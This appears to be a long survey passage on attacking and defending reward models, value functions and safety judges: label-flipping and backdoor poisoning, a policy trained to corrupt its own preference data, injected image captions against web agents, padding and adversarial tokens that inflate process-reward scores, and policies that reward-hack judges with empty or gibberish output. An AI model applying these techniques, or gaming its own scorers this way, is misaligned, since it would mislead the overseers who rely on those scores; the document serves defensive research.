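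Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of flipping a single label under DPO. Their result follows from the strengths in the earlier example. An honest pair pulls its margin up with strength 1 − σ(m), and the same pair with its label reversed pulls the margin down with strength σ(m). The total change is (1 − σ(m)) + σ(m), which is always 1 (0.12 + 0.88 in the example).

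Each flip therefore adds a push that stays the same throughout training. The push points along the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no push is longer than 2β, where β is DPO's constant. To hold the model at a chosen target, the flips must cancel the honest data's total pull away from it, which has size G, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. With G = 10 and β = 0.1, that is at least 50 flips.

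The bound can be far too low, because flips that push in different directions have a smaller combined effect. Yang and colleagues also prove conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target. By this measure, a dataset of varied comparisons is harder to attack than one full of near-duplicates. The mathematics also suggests that an attacker limited to flips can't plant a new secret word, since no flip pushes along a feature that is missing from the data. Such an attacker has to use a feature already in the data, such as a topic or a tone.

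The results are exact only for a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, though Yang and colleagues show that the constant push also appears when training a reward model with linear rewards. Their tests on real preference data were small, with 7 flipped labels among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, and they built each target to guarantee that a successful attack would exist. The theory helps in reasoning about how many labels an attacker must flip, but it does not yet give a usable estimate for a large reward model.

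### When the policy shapes its own preference data

Developers often collect preference pairs by having people compare answers from the policy they are about to train. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that a policy can corrupt its reward model through these comparisons even if every annotator is honest.

Hahm and colleagues trained a policy to write two kinds of answer when a common phrase appeared in the prompt. The good answers contained an irrelevant keyword, and the poor ones didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness and preferred the good ones. Only the preferred answer had the keyword in 41.21 per cent of the resulting pairs, compared with 0.12 per cent where only the rejected answer had it. A survey of human annotators found a similar imbalance. Preference labels record which answer is better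 but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as quality. When given pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the keyword higher 76.9 per cent of the time.

They then used the reward model for best-of-N selection, which few studies have done with a corrupted scorer. The share of answers containing the keyword rose from 20 per cent with one candidate to 60 per cent with 16. Nine other planted tendencies, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation, also became more common, to varying degrees.

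In a further experiment, the policy linked the keyword to quality on every prompt, with no trigger. The table compares the results with the maximum any scorer could have achieved. This maximum comes from the best-of-N formula, assuming each prompt had the same 45.4 per cent chance of a keyword answer.

| Candidates | Measured share with the keyword | Limit for a fully hostile scorer |
|---|---|---|
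| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

A scorer trained on honestly labelled pairs came within 10 points of the limit at every N. If the chance varied between prompts, the true limit would be lower and the scorer would be even closer to it.

Much of this came from the policy rather than the scorer. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four outside reward models that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. These models also picked more keyword answers as N grew, because this policy's answers with the keyword were better than its answers without it. Replacing a suspect reward model with a clean one therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

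To isolate the effect of the corrupted data, the researchers used it to train reward models for two ordinary policies in which the keyword had no link to quality. PPO raised the keyword rate from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other, far less than the rise to nearly 100 per cent in the original policy. They also mixed corrupted pairs into a normal dataset, and best-of-N began to amplify the keyword once those pairs made up 5 per cent of the total. These experiments all started from a policy deliberately trained to misbehave, and the researchers say it is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces one.

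### From a learned preference to a chosen answer

Most of these experiments measured what a policy wrote after training, which is indirect evidence of how a poisoned reward model would affect guided decoding. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a policy even when automatic checks supply the rewards and there is no learned reward model. A backdoor in a trained policy therefore doesn't imply that a reward model was involved. None of the experiments measured how many harmful answers result when a backdoored reward model guides an unmodified, safety-trained policy.

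*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a model's learned preferences can differ greatly from the answers it writes. The paper mainly studies poisoned datasets that also improve a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. When models trained by imitating the poisoned answers, the attack succeeded at least 82 per cent of the time. A side experiment used DPO instead, with 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned so that questions about a certain subject would get answers hostile to that subject.

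After training, the first model gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than its alternative on 98.7 per cent of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5 per cent, and the second did so on 99.6 per cent, up from 1.3 per cent. But on new prompts about the subject, the first model wrote hostile answers only 30 per cent of the time and the second only 7 per cent, up from 1 per cent for both.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains a model on the relative probability of two answers. A model that gives a poisoned answer a probability of one in 1,000 and its alternative one in 10,000 has learned to prefer the poisoned answer, but it will still write something else 999 times in 1,000. Razin and colleagues' model, which could recognise a correct route but never write one, shows the same gap between ranking and writing.

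Guided decoding could remove much of this gap, though this is an inference that Wu and colleagues didn't test. The policy writes the candidate answers and the scorer only chooses among them, so a preference that would have had little effect on the scorer's own writing can still decide which answer the user sees. Before the poisoned training, both models wrote hostile answers 1 per cent of the time. If that chance were the same on every prompt, a scorer that always ranked hostile answers highest could return one 15 per cent of the time with 16 candidates and 63 per cent with 100.

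The BenchDoor numbers are weak support on their own, because they compare training pairs with new prompts. Part of the gap may exist because the models memorised the pairs without learning a general preference, and a scorer with the same fault would also fail on new prompts. Each poisoned pair also matched a hostile answer with a similar answer that was not hostile, whereas a scorer in use has to rank the hostile answer above everything else the policy generates.

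Rando and Tramèr's results are better evidence because they tested their reward models on pairs held out from training. With 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, the smaller reward model preferred the more harmful answer in 57.5 per cent of triggered pairs, although the policy needed about ten times as much poisoned data to acquire the backdoor. Best-of-2 selection scores two answers and keeps the higher-scoring one, so the reward model's accuracy with the trigger present already measures how it selects, in this case between answers written by other models.

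There is also a theoretical reason to expect the gap to shrink in guided decoding. PPO and guided decoding target the same reweighted distribution, but PPO approaches it through many small weight updates, and only a small share of its training prompts contain the trigger. If training ends before the policy reaches that distribution on triggered prompts, the policy remains safer than the reward model's preferences imply. Guided decoding applies the scorer at full strength to every triggered prompt, so the policy's slow learning no longer offers any protection. The gap isn't universal, since BadGPT's policy learned the backdoor as thoroughly as its reward model did.

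When scores reweight tokens, the size of the preference matters too, because a wider margin gives the harmful continuation a larger boost. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a narrow preference works as well as a wide one. Rando and Tramèr found that heavier poisoning made the reward model misjudge triggered pairs by wider margins.

A backdoor may be less likely to reach a separate value model, which learns from the reward model's scores only on its own training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the poisoned reward model scores them all normally, and the value model has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. A developer who trains a value model on clean prompts might therefore avoid copying a secret-word backdoor without knowing it existed. A backdoor like GREAT's would be more likely to carry over, because a large collection of real user messages probably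 includes some angry, violent requests. Best-of-N lacks this protection when it ranks answers with the poisoned reward model itself.

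## Honest scorers misled by what they read

An attacker who can't change a scorer's weights or training data may still be able to mislead it through the text or images it reads. The clearest measurements of this effect on a value function come from web-browsing AI agents.

### One false listing

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2024) presents 200 adversarial tasks in a test environment containing a classified-ads site, a shop and a discussion forum. The agent works for an honest user. The attacker is another user of the same site, such as a seller, who can change one piece of text or one image in their own listing. The attacker can't change the rest of the page, the user's request or the agent itself. The attacker's goal might be to make the agent put their product in the basket or report a false price.

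In the main experiments, an open model captioned each image on the page before OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the agent's actions. The researchers altered the attacker's image too slightly for a person to notice, aiming to change its caption to text the attacker wanted. This worked on 92 per cent of captions, and the agent then carried out the attacker's goal in 31 per cent of tasks.

Tree search adds a value function to this agent. The policy proposes up to three different actions, the value function scores them, and the search uses the scores to pick one. Wu and colleagues also tested an agent with an evaluator, which reads a finished attempt and either accepts it or writes criticism for a second try. They could attack the policy and the scorer separately by giving the true caption to some components and the false one to others.

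| Components that received the false caption | Tree search with a value function | Second try with an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 26% | 25% |
| Scorer only | 8% | 8% |
| Both | 38% | 36% |

An uncompromised value function cut the attacker's success rate from 31 to 26 per cent, because actions that served the attacker usually fitted the user's request badly and got low scores. When the false caption also reached the value function, the rate rose to 38 per cent, so the agent would have been safer without a value function. The fall and rise amount to only ten and fourteen of the 200 tasks, so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the evaluator produced the same pattern.

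The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because a policy and a value function in the same agent normally receive the same page. Here they would also share a captioner, so one altered image would reach both. An operator who wanted the protection in the top row would have to give the value function information that the attacker can't edit.

### Tracing the attacker's influence

Wu and colleagues represent an agent as a graph, with arrows showing which component passes its output to which. Each arrow's weight, between 0 and 1, is the highest success rate the attacker could reach from that point if nobody attacked any later component.

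Suppose 80 per cent of captions contain an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy follows half of those instructions. The arrow from the captioner to the policy has a weight of 0.8, because a policy that followed every instruction would have acted on all of those captions. The arrow leaving the policy has a weight of 0.4, so the policy has halved the attacker's influence. In the real experiment, the policy reduced the weight from 0.92 to 0.31.

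Adding a component can raise or lower the weights. A component that reads only trusted information can block some of the attacker's influence, but one that reads the attacker's listing gives the attacker a new way to influence the system. An arrow's weight depends only on the components before it, so a developer who replaces a later component can reuse the earlier measurements.

When a scorer also gives advice, an attacker can exploit the advice as well as the score. With the true caption, the evaluator accepted first attempts that served the attacker in 18 per cent of tasks, compared with the 31 per cent in which the policy produced them. Second attempts brought the total to 25 per cent. With the false caption, the evaluator accepted such attempts in 21 per cent of tasks, and in another 6 per cent its written criticism pointed the policy toward the attacker's goal.

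### Attacking the value function alone

When only the value function received the false caption, the attacker succeeded in 8 per cent of tasks. The policy proposed the actions and had accurate information, so the attack could work only if the policy happened to propose an action that suited the attacker. An attack on the scorer in best-of-N is limited in the same way.

This search weakens that protection by requiring the candidate actions to differ. If a policy is nearly certain what to do, three ordinary samples will usually be the same action, and the scorer has nothing to choose between. Excluding duplicates lets in actions to which the policy gives a low probability. Wu and colleagues conclude that "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited", though they tested only this search, which considered three actions and looked one step ahead.

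The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete when not under attack. The percentages come from runs that started on the page with the listing's altered text or image, which an agent browsing freely would often never open. But better attacks could raise the rates, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the risk.

### Simple defences

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the agent with a captioner and no value function, where the attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time. It made no difference to instruct GPT-4o to trust the images over their captions and ignore instructions found on the page, or to tell it to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text reduced the rate to 27.5 per cent.

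A consistency check did much better. GPT-4o looked at each image in isolation, wrote a caption and replaced the existing one if they disagreed. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The check also needed many more calls to the model, since 70 per cent of the pages had more than ten images, and it gave a determined attacker a new target. In another experiment, images that the researchers had tuned against open models led GPT-4o to write the caption the attacker wanted 38 per cent of the time. The check therefore guarantees only that an attacker who adapts to it will succeed in at most 38 per cent of tasks.

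Newer agents remain vulnerable. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported an overall attack success rate of 32.55 per cent across open-source web agents, with lower but still meaningful rates for commercial ones. The closeness to 31 per cent is a coincidence, because the tests also cover deceptive page designs and harmful user requests. To avoid mistaking incompetence for defence, the study counts an agent as resisting an attack only if it can complete the same task when the attack is absent. Both the language model and the software around it significantly affected the results. Filtering what the agent sees and keeping its plans tied to the user's original goal helped against attacks from web pages.

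### Tokens that raise the score of bad reasoning

Process reward models score every step of a solution, so they can err at many points. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and searched for tokens that would raise the solutions' scores when added. The search requires a copy of the reward model but leaves it unchanged, and the developers of all three tested models have published the weights.

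The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the longest strings they tried. They tuned each string on eight solutions to 2024 problems and then tested it on eight solutions to 2025 problems.

| Reward model | 2024 problems, without → with added tokens | 2025 problems, without → with added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
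| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

For the smallest model, one string raised poor scores to nearly perfect ones and worked almost as well on problems that weren't used to tune it. The larger Skywork model's scores barely changed, and the Qwen model's score went down.

The failed searches are weaker evidence than the successful one. A single working string proves that Skywork-1.5B has the fault. The search on Qwen ended below its starting point, which shows only that it didn't find a good string. Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Qwen's score without any added tokens was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other.

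In a separate test of the two 7-billion-parameter models, rephrasing a solution changed most scores by less than 0.1. But adding a false assumption lowered Skywork-7B's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen. A reward model can give stable scores when only the style changes and still miss a logical error, so an operator needs to test for both.

### Scoring by the weakest step

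One possible reason for Qwen's resistance is how its step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for Qwen, which looks for the first error. Tokens at the end of a solution can directly influence the last step's score. To raise the lowest score, they would have to improve the worst step without pushing any other step below it.

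The experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Skywork-7B also resisted, even though its score came from the last step, so size or training must matter too. The researchers also put the tokens after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, made a cleaner comparison by scoring with the same Qwen model in two ways, by the average step and by the lowest. The arithmetic explains what to expect. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone appends m steps with an average score of u, the overall average changes by

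m/(k + m) × (u − r).

The average step score rises whenever the new steps score higher on average than the old ones. The minimum can't rise, because the old worst step is still there. For example, four steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have an average of 0.7 and a minimum of 0.2. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825 and leaves the minimum at 0.2. This assumes that the new steps come at the end and don't change the earlier scores.

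Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions, made the final answer wrong, and looked for edits that still raised the score. On 107 school-level problems, they tried 45 edits per problem under each rule and found 44 that raised the score under the average and one under the minimum. The largest rise under the average was 0.294. On harder problems the counts were 41 and 19, but the largest rise was 0.232 under the average and only 0.020 under the minimum. A control experiment confirmed that filler was responsible. All 47 edits that raised the score under the average added filler, and edits that only corrupted the solution never raised it.

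Other reward models have different weak points. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models with edits that left the final answer unchanged. Redundant steps raised the Qwen model's score by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of solutions. Math-Shepherd, an older model, was most sensitive to the order of the steps, and reordering them raised its score by more than a tenth in 32.8 per cent of cases. A defence against padding would not fix this sensitivity to order.

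An attacker can get around the minimum by rewriting the worst step instead of adding new ones, and no way of combining scores helps if the model rates every bad step highly. The minimum also lets one mistaken low score rule out a good solution, which would help an attacker who wants to eliminate an honest competitor.

The Qwen model also gives high scores to answers with no content. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy to maximise the model's score, it reached the maximum of 1.0 within about 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only that it would solve the problem, an answer with no mathematics and therefore no wrong steps. This happened during training, but a system that used the same scores to choose among finished answers would also favour such a reply if the policy ever wrote one.

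Training on known attacks can reduce these faults. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a game in which one model corrupts correct steps so that they still look right, and the reward model learns to catch them. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model on successful edits and then attacked it again on new problems. At least one edit worked on 8 of 54 problems before fine-tuning and on 2 to 4 afterwards. The worst remaining attack still had over half its original effect. Nearly all the edits were variations on padding, so the result doesn't show how the fine-tuned model would handle other kinds of attack.

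### From wrong mathematics to harmful text

These experiments tested process reward models on incorrect mathematics. None measured harmful content, and their success rates don't predict how often a safety scorer would approve a dangerous answer.

The arithmetic of padding also applies to safety scores, because it doesn't depend on what the scores mean. If a system rates the safety of an answer passage by passage, nine harmless passages scoring 0.95 and one harmful passage scoring 0.05 have an average of 0.86, which might well pass a filter, but a minimum of 0.05. The minimum also seems the more natural rule for safety, since a dangerous passage is no less dangerous in a long and otherwise harmless answer. However, it would favor answers that say very little.

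Experiments on safety judges give more direct evidence about harm. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short fixed texts before or after 300 otherwise unchanged harmful replies. One addition changed 19.9 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A different addition changed 12.3 per cent of the verdicts of Llama Guard 4, Meta's filtering classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, built for the same purpose, never changed more than 1.2 per cent of its verdicts, which is less than it ordinarily changes when rating the same text twice.

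Taking a majority vote over three ratings didn't help much, as GPT-4o-mini still got 18.2 per cent wrong. New grading instructions, which told it to ignore tone and consider only usable harmful content, cut the figure to 1.7 per cent. An operator can make that change without retraining anything. Style matters even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), having a language model retell answers in another style raised by 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that one judge missed.

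In guided decoding the policy writes the candidates, so an outsider can't attach text to them directly, but a user can prompt the policy to add it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which the prompt leads the policy to scatter distracting symbols through its own answer before a judge reads it. The survey also covers attackers who supply one candidate in a comparison without seeing the others. Text they tuned on a small open model succeeded 88 per cent of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 per cent against GPT-4. Both models are old now, but the result suggests that keeping a judge's weights secret isn't much protection by itself.

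### Gibberish with top marks

Sometimes a policy finds a scorer's weakness by itself. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, reports training an agent with a language model as the judge. The agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex strings of code, which the judge wrongly accepted. Adding a check on style solved the problem.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, deliberately searched for such text by training a language model to produce meaningless strings that a reward model would rate highly, using only the scores as feedback. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.5 and the gibberish an average of 43.8, and all 800 gibberish samples outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Samples from a second version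 of the attack averaged 33.6, and 97.6 per cent of them outscored the GPT-5 answer.

The reward model doesn't give high scores to all gibberish. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5. Length also mattered, at least in the second version, where cutting the high-scoring strings from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered their average score from over 30 to about 7. None of this was visible in the benchmark ranking, presumably because the benchmark contains ordinary answers.

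Guided decoding is well protected against this kind of text because a normal policy almost never writes it. The best gibberish beat GPT-5 by about 26 points. Under the whole-answer reweighting rule with β = 1, a 26-point advantage multiplies the odds by e²⁶, or roughly 200 billion, but over 2,048 tokens that is a boost of only 1.3 per cent per token. If the policy considers each token of the gibberish, on average, just 2 per cent less likely than each token of an ordinary answer of the same length, the ordinary answer remains more probable. Best-of-N could select the gibberish only if it appeared among the samples.

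That defence disappears when someone else supplies the candidates, for example when a system ranks web documents or submissions from several agents. It also weakens if the operator trains the policy on the scores without a KL penalty. In those settings, a fluency check would probably catch gibberish but not the readable additions that changed the safety judges' verdicts.

### Searching as if the scores were wrong

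An operator can also change the search so that it relies less on each score. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, start from the step-by-step version of reward hacking. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose the policy has written one viable partial solution and 15 hopeless ones, and each score contains some random error. A large error is then more likely to favour at least one of the hopeless solutions than to favour the viable one. A weak policy worsens this imbalance between hopeless and viable solutions.

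The losses also accumulate, because a search that has discarded its last viable partial solution can't recover. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that at each step, a ten-step search fails about 40 per cent of the time. Keeping several partial solutions lowers the risk at each step but doesn't remove it.

Their method, maximin search, assumes the worst about the errors. At each stage it keeps the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

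total score − B × √(sum of similarities).

The sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical solutions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and B is the assumed size of the errors. The rule assumes that the errors are smooth, meaning that similar solutions get similar errors. Joo and Klabjan proved that, under this assumption, the subtracted term equals the largest possible error in the set's total score.

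Two identical solutions have four similarities of 1, so the penalty is 2B. Two unrelated solutions are each similar only to themselves, so the penalty is about 1.41B. With B = 0.5, the search keeps the unrelated pair unless the identical pair scores at least 0.29 more in total. Keeping the unrelated pair gives the search an alternative if the reward model has overrated one kind of solution.

Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small language models on four sets of mathematics problems. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons and added less than 1 per cent to the running time in their standard set-up. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary search guided by the same reward model, but a simple average of the relative gains in their results table comes to between 3 and 28 per cent, depending on the language model and the number of candidates.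 Most of the average gain comes from the competition problems, where in one case accuracy doubled from 4.4 to 8.9 per cent, or four more correct answers in 90 attempts. On MATH-500, a larger set, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

They also added random noise to the scores on 100 problems. At one fairly high level of noise, ordinary search lost 12.7 per cent of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4 per cent. The reward model's step scores estimate a probability, so they range from 0 to 1, and noise of that size is as large as the whole range. Maximin search may therefore have lost little partly because it didn't depend much on the scores for these problems.

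Random noise is much easier to defend against than an attacker. The reward model in these tests was Skywork-1.5B, whose score for flawed reasoning jumped from 0.237 to 0.954 when Tiwari and colleagues added the right tokens. A jump that abrupt can violate the smoothness assumption unless B is very large. The method also averages the step scores, which leaves it open to padding. It measures similarity using the reward model's internal activity, which crafted text might also distort.

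Maximin search could still keep honest alternatives alongside a crafted one that scores highly, but it offers no protection when only one candidate is chosen. A set of one always has a similarity sum of 1, so the penalty is always B and the rule picks the candidate with the highest score.

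## Inspecting a reward model for tampering

An operator who wants more protection than a cautious search can give might inspect the reward model before using it. This is harder than inspecting a chatbot because a reward model returns only a number, rather than an answer that a tester can read and check for problems.

### What a score hides

A single score means little, because every reward model has its own scale. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same question and the same set of one-token answers. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. A tester can detect a planted preference only by comparing the scores of two answers and already knowing which should score higher.

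Comparisons can expose a reward model that was tampered with to prefer worse answers on one topic, if the tester thinks to check that topic. Suppose the model picks the better answer 74 per cent of the time on ordinary topics and 28 per cent on its target topic, as in the earlier backdoor example. If the tester uses twenty labelled pairs per topic and flags any topic with ten or fewer correct choices, the test will miss a target topic about 1 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary one about 2 per cent of the time. But testing 500 topics would take 10,000 labelled pairs and produce about nine false alarms, and it could still miss a narrow target that none of those topics covers.

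Testing a reward model on ordinary pairs of answers won't expose a secret trigger, however many pairs are used. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that rewording the answers and looking for preferences that change when they shouldn't would also mislead a tester. The researchers had GPT-4o reword pairs of answers, keeping the meaning, until the reward model reversed its preference. This worked on 41.0 per cent of the safety pairs that a clean, highly ranked Skywork model had judged correctly, but on only 30.7 per cent for one of Rando and Tramèr's backdoored models, which had 10 per cent of its training data poisoned. The backdoored model was the most stable of the four they tested, yet its trigger reversed 92.5 per cent of its correct preferences.

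A value model's score predicts the average reward a partial answer will get once it is finished, so a tester can also check that prediction. The tester can have the policy finish the same partial answer 100 times, score the results with a trusted reward model, and compare their average with the value model's score. This takes a lot of computation and finds faults only in the partial answers the tester tries.

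### Features that people can read

Some researchers look inside the reward model instead. A neural network represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one idea, because the network packs many ideas into the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each list as a sum of features:

internal activity ≈ constant + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

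Each f is a fixed pattern, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps most z values at zero, so any piece of text activates only a few features. People can read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what it represents.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this to two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept the 32 with the top rating.

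In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time. The labels are still rough. For example, the paper lists one feature as a sign of unsafe answers, although GPT-4o and a human annotator both described it as active in text about avoiding harm. A small experiment suggests that at least one feature affects the scores. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

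Shi and colleagues then used these features to score every training pair by how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one. When they reversed the labels on the top 0.5 per cent, about 510 pairs, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard safety test fell from 92.3 to 83.1 per cent. Reversing the top 5 per cent cut it to 71.8 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3 per cent, so an operator who tested only general chat would have missed the damage. Reversing a random 5 per cent left safety accuracy at 92.8 per cent.

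The ranking could help an auditor as well as an attacker. Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of its score, so a pair at +6 moves to −6 and drops from near the top to near the bottom. Because both answers share a prompt, the score depends mainly on what the answers contain. An auditor might therefore find poisoned pairs without knowing the secret trigger in their prompts, as long as the reward model that supplies the features is clean.

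Shi and colleagues didn't test this. They removed the lowest-ranked pairs from the original data, without planting any poison first. Removing 4 per cent raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent for the larger. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs directly, the smaller model reached at most 92.8 per cent.

An auditor needs the training data for any of this, and someone who downloads a finished reward model usually won't have it. The 32 features cover only safety, so a planted preference for a company's products could go unnoticed. A low rank doesn't prove tampering. In one pair near the bottom, the preferred answer gave practical help making an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon and the rejected one refused, which is a reasonable preference. An attacker who knew the test could choose pairs whose reversed scores stay in the middle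 of the ranking, though these would probably do less damage to safety.

### A backdoor's trace in the features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies sparse autoencoders to a trained reward model that contains a backdoor. The researchers measured how much each feature's activity differed between the two answers in a pair, using some pairs with Rando and Tramèr's trigger in the prompt and some without. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to recognise the pairs with the trigger.

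On pairs held out from training, the classifier was right 92.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 54.3 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, when it used the raw internal activity. On a second dataset, which covered factual accuracy, the two classifiers were right 99.3 and 88.7 per cent of the time.

To repair the model, the researchers suppressed the 200 features whose activity rose most when the trigger was present. Suppressing them during scoring restored the correct preference in 95.1 per cent of the safety pairs that the trigger had reversed, and the model kept 95.6 per cent of its correct preferences on normal pairs. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1 per cent of the reversed safety pairs. A second method, which learned a correction to the score from all the features, restored 21.3 per cent of the safety pairs but 91.5 per cent of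 the factual ones.

Both the classifier and the repair required knowing the trigger in advance, because the researchers needed triggered examples to calibrate them. Someone who knows the trigger could more simply delete it from prompts before scoring. The study's tests on variations absent from calibration used a clean reward model and covered new phrases and rewordings, but not new triggers. Detection accuracy fell from 93.9 to 83.1 per cent for the phrases and from 94.6 to 72.5 per cent for the rewordings. The paper lists detection without prior knowledge as future work.

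The classifier would also be hard to use on live traffic if the trigger is rare. If it wrongly flags 7.3 per cent of normal pairs, in line with its overall error rate, and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, it would raise about 730 false alarms for each real one. The more useful result may be that the trigger's effect was concentrated in about 1 per cent of the features, since an inspector could look for this pattern without knowing the trigger. The study doesn't test a reward model that is hostile on one topic, or an attacker who trains the backdoor to leave a fainter trace.

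### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues inspected reward models from the outside, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, which produced about 128,000 scores for each model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each model based on Gemma.

The rankings showed preferences that an accuracy test would not. One model ranked words for love and wonder highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highly and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also ranked some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, even though the question had nothing to do with those groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of safety training data.

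To use this to find tampering, an auditor would need to know what an untampered model's ranking looks like, but untampered models disagree a great deal. In a second test, the models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that internet users had also ranked. The average correlation between two models was 0.55, where 1 means identical order, so they put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' combined ranking placed it about 6,591st, with no sign that anyone had planted the difference. Comparing a suspect model with others built on the same base model would reduce the noise somewhat, since the study found that reward models inherit some of their preferences from the base model.

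The audit is most likely to detect a trigger that sits in the answer and earns a fixed bonus. If the trigger is a single token, it might appear at the top of the ranking. The audit varies only the answer, so it would miss a trigger in the prompt. To find one, a tester could fix two answers and insert each token into the prompt in turn. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that takes 256,000 scores per pair of answers, as many as the original audit needed for one Gemma model. A single-token trigger would reverse the reward model's preference between the two answers, and the tester could confirm it on other pairs.

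An attacker who knew about this search would use a longer trigger. A vocabulary of that size has about 16 billion two-token sequences, too many to try. Christian and colleagues used a guided search to look for longer answers with extreme scores, but such a search can miss some of them. A reward model tampered with on only one topic would also pass unless the auditor's question happened to concern that topic.

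### Turning guided decoding on the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used guided decoding to look for a reward model's mistakes. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that reliably writes good answers. At each step, it favours whichever of the policy's five most likely tokens gives the text the lowest score from the reward model, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. Because the policy is good, the result should still be a good answer, but one that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, the researchers took a policy trained on reversed preferences and guided it toward high scores.

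In one example about what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the search produced a clumsy refusal that scored −3.56, while an answer suggesting something that might cause an allergic reaction scored 0.73.

The researchers ran the search on the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model had fitted best, which earlier research suggested have the most influence on it. They then added the mistakes they found to the training data, with correct labels, and trained a new reward model from scratch. The new model generally did better when the researchers made answers longer, repeated phrases or misspelled words, but slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on normal pairs was lower than the original model's, at 62.7 per cent instead of 63.3 on one dataset and 67.0 instead of 68.8 on the other. These differences amount to three and nine answers out of 512.

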